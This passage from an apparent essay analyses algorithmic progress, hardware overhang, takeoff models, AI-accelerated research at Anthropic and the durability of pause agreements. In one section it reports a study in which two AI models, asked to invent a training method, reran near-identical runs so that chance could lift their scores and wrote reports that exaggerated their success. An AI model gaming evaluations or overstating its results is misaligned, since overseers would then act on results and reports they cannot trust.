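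The division between scale-dependent and constant gains is also uncertain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixtures of experts grows with compute, reaching a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2. The same article cites a finding that filtering training data helps less as compute grows, until not filtering at all works best. Gains like this would be most useful on small machines.

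### Newer estimates of yearly progress

Estimates of how fast the required compute falls still differ widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites a factor of 3 to 60 a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It estimates k, how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute within a family of models, and Δb, how much capability rises each year at fixed compute. A year of better algorithms then has the same effect as multiplying compute by exp(Δb/k), which is about 6 with the paper's averages of Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168. But k is in the denominator of an exponent, so small differences in k change the result a lot. The value of k from Meta's LLaMA 2 models implies a factor of 4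 a year, and the value from LLaMA 3.1 implies 20.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models and separated progress shared by the whole field from the advantages of particular companies. The shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

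For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author instead retrained models from scratch, combining public model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year, well below the factor of 44 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

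*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) focuses on the compute needed to run models. In its main source, the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli pooled this figure with three estimates for training and got 2.5-fold a year.

| Source | Gain per year | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | Retrained small models |
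| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Not given as a yearly rate | Extrapolated experiments, 2012–2023 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 | Four pooled estimates |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 | Not given as a yearly rate | One benchmark, shared progress only |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 | Combined benchmarks |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 | Personal best guess, including post-training |

Part of the disagreement is statistical. Companies publish few compute figures, so a couple of models can determine the estimated trend. In an example from Epoch AI's essay, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the gain over a year would be 240-million-fold. Many estimates also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth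 rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

The estimates also count different things. Researchers usually leave out the larger model's compute when they count a distilled model's, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Better data also improves scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning more than it improves loss on a fixed text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data explains most of the measured gain, though he sees signs that changes to architectures and optimisers have begun to contribute more.

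In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and the correction to Kaplan and colleagues' advice. As a check, he uses nanochat, a small open project that can train a model to match GPT-2 for about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. He guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better algorithms and 2.5 from better use of the chips. If this split is roughly right, the large fall in cost included only a modest improvement in the learning algorithm.

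I expect the low figures to be most accurate for small machines and fixed, publicly known methods, and the high figures to include gains from data, distillation and scale.

### How much compute discoveries take

Hardware fast enough to run a better algorithm may still be too slow to find it. Stockfish's developers test a change by playing thousands of quick games. In Hippke's measurements, a good 2021 processor examines about 11,500 times as many positions per second as a 1995 Pentium. A test that takes an hour on the 2021 processor would have taken 16 months on the Pentium.

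*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and adds up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight GPUs. Eight H100s at 40% of their peak speed could repeat them in three and a half hours. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. The test of ZeRO, which spreads a training run over many GPUs, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

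Barnett then looked at what would have happened if governments had capped researchers' compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100s. Either cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that such caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the typical one will need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

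His figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the real totals were higher. But researchers under a cap would have used their compute more carefully.

A bigger difficulty is that the catalogue counts every innovation equally, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to two. The transformer took little compute to discover, but the correction to Kaplan and colleagues' advice took a lot because, as Byrnes notes, finding the mistake required many very large training runs, and the mistake mattered little until runs were large. A cap on compute per run would also have limited the value of any discovery it allowed. Researchers restricted to 10¹⁸ FLOP per run could have found the transformer, but in the fitted curves it would have cut the compute they needed by a factor of 91, and they could never have used the larger gains it gives in bigger runs.

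The hardest algorithms to find would be those that look worse in small tests. In the fitted curves, the transformer overtakes the LSTM at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, which any laptop can perform. If a new method overtook the transformer only at 10²⁴ FLOP, it would look worse in every test a university could afford. Forethought argues that larger budgets make scale-dependent methods easier to notice, since even a clumsy version of the transformer would obviously beat an LSTM today. Byrnes's small group with a few GPUs could find a brain-like algorithm only if its advantage appears at small scale.

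### What this means for idle machines

Old and idle hardware therefore holds much less latent capability than a figure like 22,000 suggests. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress may amount to only a factor of 20, less than the 32 they attribute to ten years of Moore's law. Forethought made a similar calculation from an earlier draft of their paper, which gave a higher total. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubled every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain came from the switch to transformers. Smaller gains in small runs would also reduce what developers could store up during a pause in large training runs. Owners of small machines could get the larger gains only by linking enough of them for one large run.

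If someone finds another method with a steeper scaling curve, however, the largest clusters will gain the most from it, and the leading developers could use it at once. The experiments on past algorithms can't be used to estimate how likely that is. Hippke expects future algorithms to use today's hardware two to three orders of magnitude better, but he bases this figure on an analogy with chess, and a large past improvement may just as well mean that less remains to be found.

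There is also good evidence that modest hardware has gained a lot in practice. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed for a low score on a demanding knowledge test fell 50-fold in about two years, to an amount that eight H100s could supply in nine days. At the frontier, by contrast, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. Much of the gain for small models probably came from better data and from distillation, which needs a larger model to learn from. Byrnes says distillation is the main reason that the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality falls by about two thirds each year. That rate is the most relevant one for hardware overhang in the default sense, because it lets a fixed stock of chips run about three times as many equally capable copies every year. But if Byrnes is right, the increase depends on someone continuing to train better large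 models first.

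## What this means for forecasts of rapid progress

A new algorithm, a new chip or a larger datacentre could each speed up AI. A forecaster can compare them by converting each gain into years of ordinary progress and then estimating how quickly it would arrive.

### Converting a gain into years

If compute grows by a factor of g each year, a method with a compute-equivalent gain of s is worth ln s / ln g years of progress, as in the argument for gradualism. At 4.1-fold growth, a 30-fold gain is worth 2.4 years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) puts annual growth at about fourfold. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, and spending on them grows about 2.5-fold. At fourfold growth, the same 30-fold gain is worth 2.5 years, and at Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth, it is worth 2.1 years.

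These figures overstate the jump, because ordinary progress includes better algorithms as well as more compute. A fairer comparison uses effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a 30-fold gain equals about 1.5 years of ordinary progress.

| Gain | Better chips, flat spending (1.5-fold a year) | Training compute (4-fold) | Effective compute (10-fold) | Twice that pace (100-fold) |
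|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 4.9 years | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 8.4 years | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 17 years | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The last column is for a developer that improves its models twice as fast as the historical trend, roughly what outside evaluators found at Anthropic in late 2026. A single discovery stands out less when ordinary progress is faster. If investment stalled, a 30-fold discovery would look like eight years of ordinary progress.

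The usual estimates of algorithmic progress already include past discoveries, such as the switch to transformers, so a forecaster who adds every expected discovery to the trend counts some of them twice. Progress would rise above the trend only if new discoveries were larger or more frequent than past ones.

The gain can also be expressed in terms of task length. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate, and the paper estimates algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, so effective compute grew about 11-fold a year. On those figures, a 30-fold gain in effective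 compute would make the tasks about five times as long, for example fifty hours instead of ten.

### Installed chips and new chips

An algorithm that runs well on installed chips could deliver its full gain within one training run, which takes a few months. If the resulting models also needed less compute to run, the same machines could run more copies as soon as training ended.

Suppose instead that the 30-fold gain requires a new chip, and that the algorithm is useless on old ones. A developer then needs only a thirtieth as many new chips to match its whole existing fleet. If the number of new chips reaches 10% of the old fleet after one year, 30% after two and 100% after three, the developer has 3, 9 and then 30 times the useful compute it would otherwise have had. If compute normally grows fourfold a year, each of these roughly threefold increases adds about 0.8 years of progress to the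 usual year. Progress runs at a little under twice its normal speed for three years.

A new chip design loses some of its advantage before the first delivery because ordinary chips keep improving. Their performance per dollar grows about 3.4-fold in three years, so a 100-fold advantage when work begins shrinks to about 30-fold at a launch three years later.

This gradual rollout depends on the assumption that factories can't supply the whole fleet at once. With enough advance orders, the first year's deliveries could be larger and the jump sharper. But forecasters would have warning from those orders and from the prototypes that led someone to place them.

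### What each takeoff model depends on

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, published with Open Philanthropy in 2023, defines takeoff as the period between AI that could do 20% of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. The length of takeoff depends mainly on the gap in effective compute needed to train the two AIs and on how fast effective compute grows. At tenfold growth a year, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years to close and a 100-fold gap takes two, or less if AI speeds up research along the way. Davidson's central guess for the gap was about 10,000-fold, and he thought a takeoff of under three years was about as likely as not.

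The distance matters most in this model, but there is little direct evidence about it. Byrnes expects at most two years between the first clearly relevant results and superintelligence, so he in effect believes the distance is very short for a brain-like algorithm.

Forethought's work on a software-only explosion asks what happens if AI systems take over all the research while the stock of chips stays fixed. The key parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort doubles. If A is the efficiency of the software and L is research labour, a simple version is

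growth rate of A ∝ L · A^(−1/r)

The second factor represents ideas getting harder to find. When AIs do the research, better software lets the same chips do more of it, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(1−1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes three months, the results are:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the previous one | Time for a 1,000-fold improvement |
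|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6.2 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.6 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months |

Progress accelerates if the value is above 1, until it approaches some limit on what the chips can do, and slows down if the value is below 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's central estimate in 2025 was about 1.2, but their range extended well below 1, so their evidence did not rule out either outcome.

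Forethought also considers explosions in which AI designs better chips or helps build more factories to make them. Their speed depends on how long it takes to turn an improved design into working machines. Even if r is somewhat below 1, a growing supply of chips could keep progress accelerating, though more slowly than in a pure software explosion.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a model with more stages. Once AI can do all the coding, the outcome depends largely on research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. Takeoff is fast if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

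*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a simpler model based on the group's milestones and one of its worked examples. In it, takeoff lasts 18 months, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, and research becomes ten times as productive between the two milestones. The second half of the progress between them takes about three of those 18 months.

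In Gan's equations, a stock of spare hardware would also shorten takeoff. If developers reached the first milestone with four times as much compute, takeoff would last about 11 months instead of 18, and with 30 times as much, about five. If compute instead stopped growing at that milestone, takeoff would last about 32 months. These calculations do not estimate how likely each scenario is, but they show that hardware can greatly change the length of a software-driven takeoff.

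### Whether experiments limit a software explosion

Forethought's simple equation leaves out the compute that researchers need to test their ideas. A million AI researchers sharing one small cluster would spend most of their time waiting for results. The dispute is about how well more thought can replace more experiments, for example through better-chosen tests, smaller models or fewer bugs.

Economists describe this with a parameter ρ. If labour L and experiment compute E matter equally at the start, research output relative to its starting level is

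output = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 0, the formula becomes √(L·E), and enough labour can always make up for limited compute. When ρ is negative, extra labour eventually stops helping. With experiment compute fixed, the results are:

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

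The rows differ so little at ten times the labour that ordinary measurement error could hide the differences, but with unlimited labour the same differences determine whether progress only doubles or explodes. Data from today's AI companies therefore can't settle the dispute.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the parameter in 2025 from the spending of four AI companies. They found that labour and compute were good substitutes in one version of their analysis, but strong complements in another that allowed for experiments growing along with the largest models. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, conclude that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. For instance, a company could give similar teams different amounts of compute and compare what they discover.

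Supporters of a software explosion can point to Barnett's evidence that many past innovations needed little compute. But researchers can test some ideas only at full scale, such as the correction to Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size. Extra AI researchers can't avoid such a test if the effect doesn't exist in a small model.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best direct evidence on AI-driven research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the investigation. The team examined internal results and data on compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and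 tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a central figure of about 1.9, relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't use the report to judge how much experiment compute matters.

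The result surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra belongs to METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning has four steps:

1. If training compute stays on its old path, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for effective compute to double its pace. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
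2. Since the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain, she widens this to 2 to 3 times.
3. Labour and experiment compute matter about equally in her model, so labour has to rise by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
4. After months of faster progress, the easiest ideas are gone, so the figure today may be about 10.

For the first step, if compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, doubling the overall pace does require algorithms to improve 2.8 times as fast. The final figure is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic staff informally report, but self-reports are weak evidence, and Cotra describes her own figure as very uncertain.

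METR had earlier reached a lower minimum from a different measurement. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026) calculated that, if the code was of similar quality and no wordier, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. For example, if coding used to take half a researcher's time and mattered as much as everything else, eight times the code would multiply output by √8, or about 2.8. Faster work on other tasks would raise the figure further.

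In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of the speedup comes from AI. He argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more compute. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times the labour if R&D compute stays on its old path, but only 2.5 times the labour if compute rises by the same factor. He concludes that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration.

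METR found that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out this argument, because companies also use R&D compute to test ideas. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration at Anthropic is partly due to hardware, and it would weaken if experiment compute stopped growing. Even Cotra's account requires AI's contribution to keep rising, since each new idea is harder to find than the last. If it does rise and the acceleration compounds, she says, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

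### Whether models can invent a training method

A new learning algorithm is much harder to find than a faster version of a known program. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI models could invent such an algorithm. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a new post-training technique, then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced this method.

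GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after an adjustment for its slower training. Its improvement seems to have come from methods it already had access to. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Both also wrote reports that exaggerated their success.

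A lack of compute is unlikely to explain this failure. Running H100s at 40% of their peak speed for 3,000 GPU-hours would provide about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a hundred times what the experiments in the original transformer paper used. Newer models that already knew the human method did better but still failed to match it, so they also had difficulty carrying out an idea. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year ago.

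*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies with a similar result and points out that most benchmarks of AI research contain only narrow tasks with easily checked answers. METR also mostly measures performance on such tasks. The two kinds of evidence are compatible if AI now greatly speeds up work on known methods but rarely finds new ones.

In a panel discussion summarised in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill of the company Baseten asked how far transformers with reinforcement learning are from the best learner that today's chips could run. He suggested that AI development could stall if further progress requires a new paradigm and present AI can't invent one. On this view, AI-driven research would soon exhaust the improvements to the current approach, and people would still have to find the missing algorithm.

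### Forecasts if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute, and not labour, limits algorithmic progress. In their model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A depends on experiment compute E as

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute grows steadily, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times E's. Algorithmic progress and the growth of training compute then both slow when compute growth slows, so the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to 14.

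Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this with two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with compute along roughly straight lines of similar slope. The lines levelled off a little at the top, and they do not consider the test decisive.

Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model forecasts that AI will first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the forecast delay is seven years.

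These dates now look too late. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, half the doubling time used in the forecast. Compute growth had not doubled, so something else must have changed the relation between compute and time horizon. It may have been reinforcement learning on graded tasks, or companies' focus on coding, which the tests measure.

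If experiments are the bottleneck, the forecast's main lesson holds, and a lasting slowdown in compute would delay later milestones the most. If labour can replace experiments and r is above 1, progress could accelerate even on a fixed stock of chips. The two assumptions imply similar progress for most of the past, when compute and research effort grew together, but they lead to opposite forecasts if compute stops growing.

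### Overhang after a pause

In 2023 Sam Altman argued in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that starting sooner would make takeoff slower, because the first AGI would have less spare compute to use. Gan's equations give a rough estimate of the effect. If only compute changes, growing fourfold a year, a one-year delay in reaching the first milestone shortens takeoff from 18 months to 11, and a two-year delay shortens it to 6.5. Takeoff still ends later, 23 months after the original starting date with a one-year delay and about 30 months after it with a two-year delay, but people have less time to react once takeoff begins.

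Altman's argument holds only if an early start doesn't increase the supply of chips. His later plans for chip plants and the industry's spending on datacentres weaken it, because they add to the stock of chips that a better future algorithm could use.

If hardware kept improving during a ban on training larger models, developers could catch up abruptly when the ban ended. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped a technology, an important input kept improving, and rapid growth then returned the technology to its old trend. He found no good example.

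The closest example of an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Two years of very rapid progress followed, but the record did not quite reach its old trend before progress paused again. Few people had much money to spend on record attempts, so a more important industry might have used jet engines sooner.

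Optical cables fit the expected curve better, but the pause came from the technology itself. Most new generations of cable needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement. Heninger excludes this case because no policy caused the delay. It is still a useful precedent for the possibility that algorithms and chips stop improving until both change together.

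The search provides limited evidence, even with several hundred graphs, because few of those technologies could have shown an overhang. Very few went through a pause imposed from outside followed by a full return to normal. Heninger suggests this is because governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with lasting rules, as happened after the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, and because investors and skilled workers may have left by the time a ban ends.

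One reply is that AI differs from these technologies because compute keeps getting cheaper and developers already know how to use more of it. A faster car needs a new design, whereas an AI company could run a larger version of its existing training program. Heninger answers that AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for TPUs, so a pause would reduce demand for chips and slow their improvement. Record-breaking cars, by contrast, had almost no effect on demand for jet engines.

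The growth figures from Genewein and colleagues show how much depends on spending. Suppose a pause lasts five years:

| During the pause | Increase in affordable training compute | Years of earlier compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and spending grow as before (4-fold a year) | 1,024 | 5.0 |
| Chips improve as before, spending is flat (1.5-fold) | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| Chips improve more slowly, spending is flat (1.2-fold) | 2.5 | 0.7 |

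The 1.2-fold rate is only an example. Full catch-up requires companies to keep buying exponentially more hardware while they are banned from using it for larger training runs. That is implausible if a pause also shrinks the AI business, but quite plausible if companies can still sell existing models, because they would need the chips to serve customers. After the ban, developers could move those chips to training. The details of a pause therefore matter more than a general analogy with cars or cables.

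### Agreements that have to outlast the chips

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries that freezes the frontier. At the start, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to reach the frontier in secret. Compute doubles every six months throughout the pause. After two years of compliance, the follower has not advanced but could catch up in 5.7 months, because it has far more hardware.

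The leader then has less time to detect cheating and respond, so deterrence requires more monitoring. In the example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating, and a voluntary agreement is no longer worthwhile. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. If the cost stays the same but both sides do verified safety research, the agreement remains worthwhile for 25.5 months. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause, which is longer than any of these periods.

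The exact number of months depends on the payoffs Gan assumes and on compute continuing to grow as before. If a pause reduced demand for chips, as Heninger expects, the agreement would last longer. An agreement that also limited new AI chips would slow compute growth directly, but countries would have to monitor chip factories as well as training runs.

A company that slows down alone gains little time. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, a company that cuts the share of its compute used for research from 50% to 25% reaches the end of takeoff in 22 months instead of 18. The slower company does its later research with more hardware. If Tadepalli is right that R&D compute drives much of the current acceleration, limiting total R&D compute would be more effective than limiting the share of compute used for R&D.

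### Signs to watch

People who think only engineering remains have reason to watch how fast compute grows and how companies use it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular measurements of how labs allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. If compute growth slowed and models trained with a fixed recipe also improved more slowly, the forecast of Whitfill and colleagues would become more useful. If progress stayed rapid while compute was flat, that would mean better methods had become the main source of gains.

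The first evidence for the hardware lottery would be a method that runs badly on GPUs but beats transformers in comparisons that give both the same number of operations. It would have to win at several model sizes, preferably by a margin that grows with size. The next sign would be large orders for chips that suit the method. Those chips would take years to arrive, so a forecaster could wait for the comparisons before predicting a jump and still have time to warn people.

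A missing algorithm might give much less warning. One sign would be a small model, trained without help from a larger one, that learned to do something only the largest models could do before. Another would be a leading company suddenly shifting much of its compute from its usual recipe to an undisclosed project. Repeats of Epoch AI's invention test would also be useful to follow, because an AI that matched an unfamiliar human method could begin to search for the missing algorithm itself. Epoch AI has also divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one. Progress in choosing and testing new ideas would matter more to this search than further progress in coding.

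If algorithms and hardware adapt to each other, most advances should be modest and build on products already in use. Forecasters can test this by measuring the size of each improvement at the scale of the largest models, whether it came from a chip, a kernel or a change to the network. A steady series of twofold and threefold gains would fit this view. A single change worth more than tenfold would bring over a year of ordinary progress at once, and several such changes in a few years would be strong evidence against this view.
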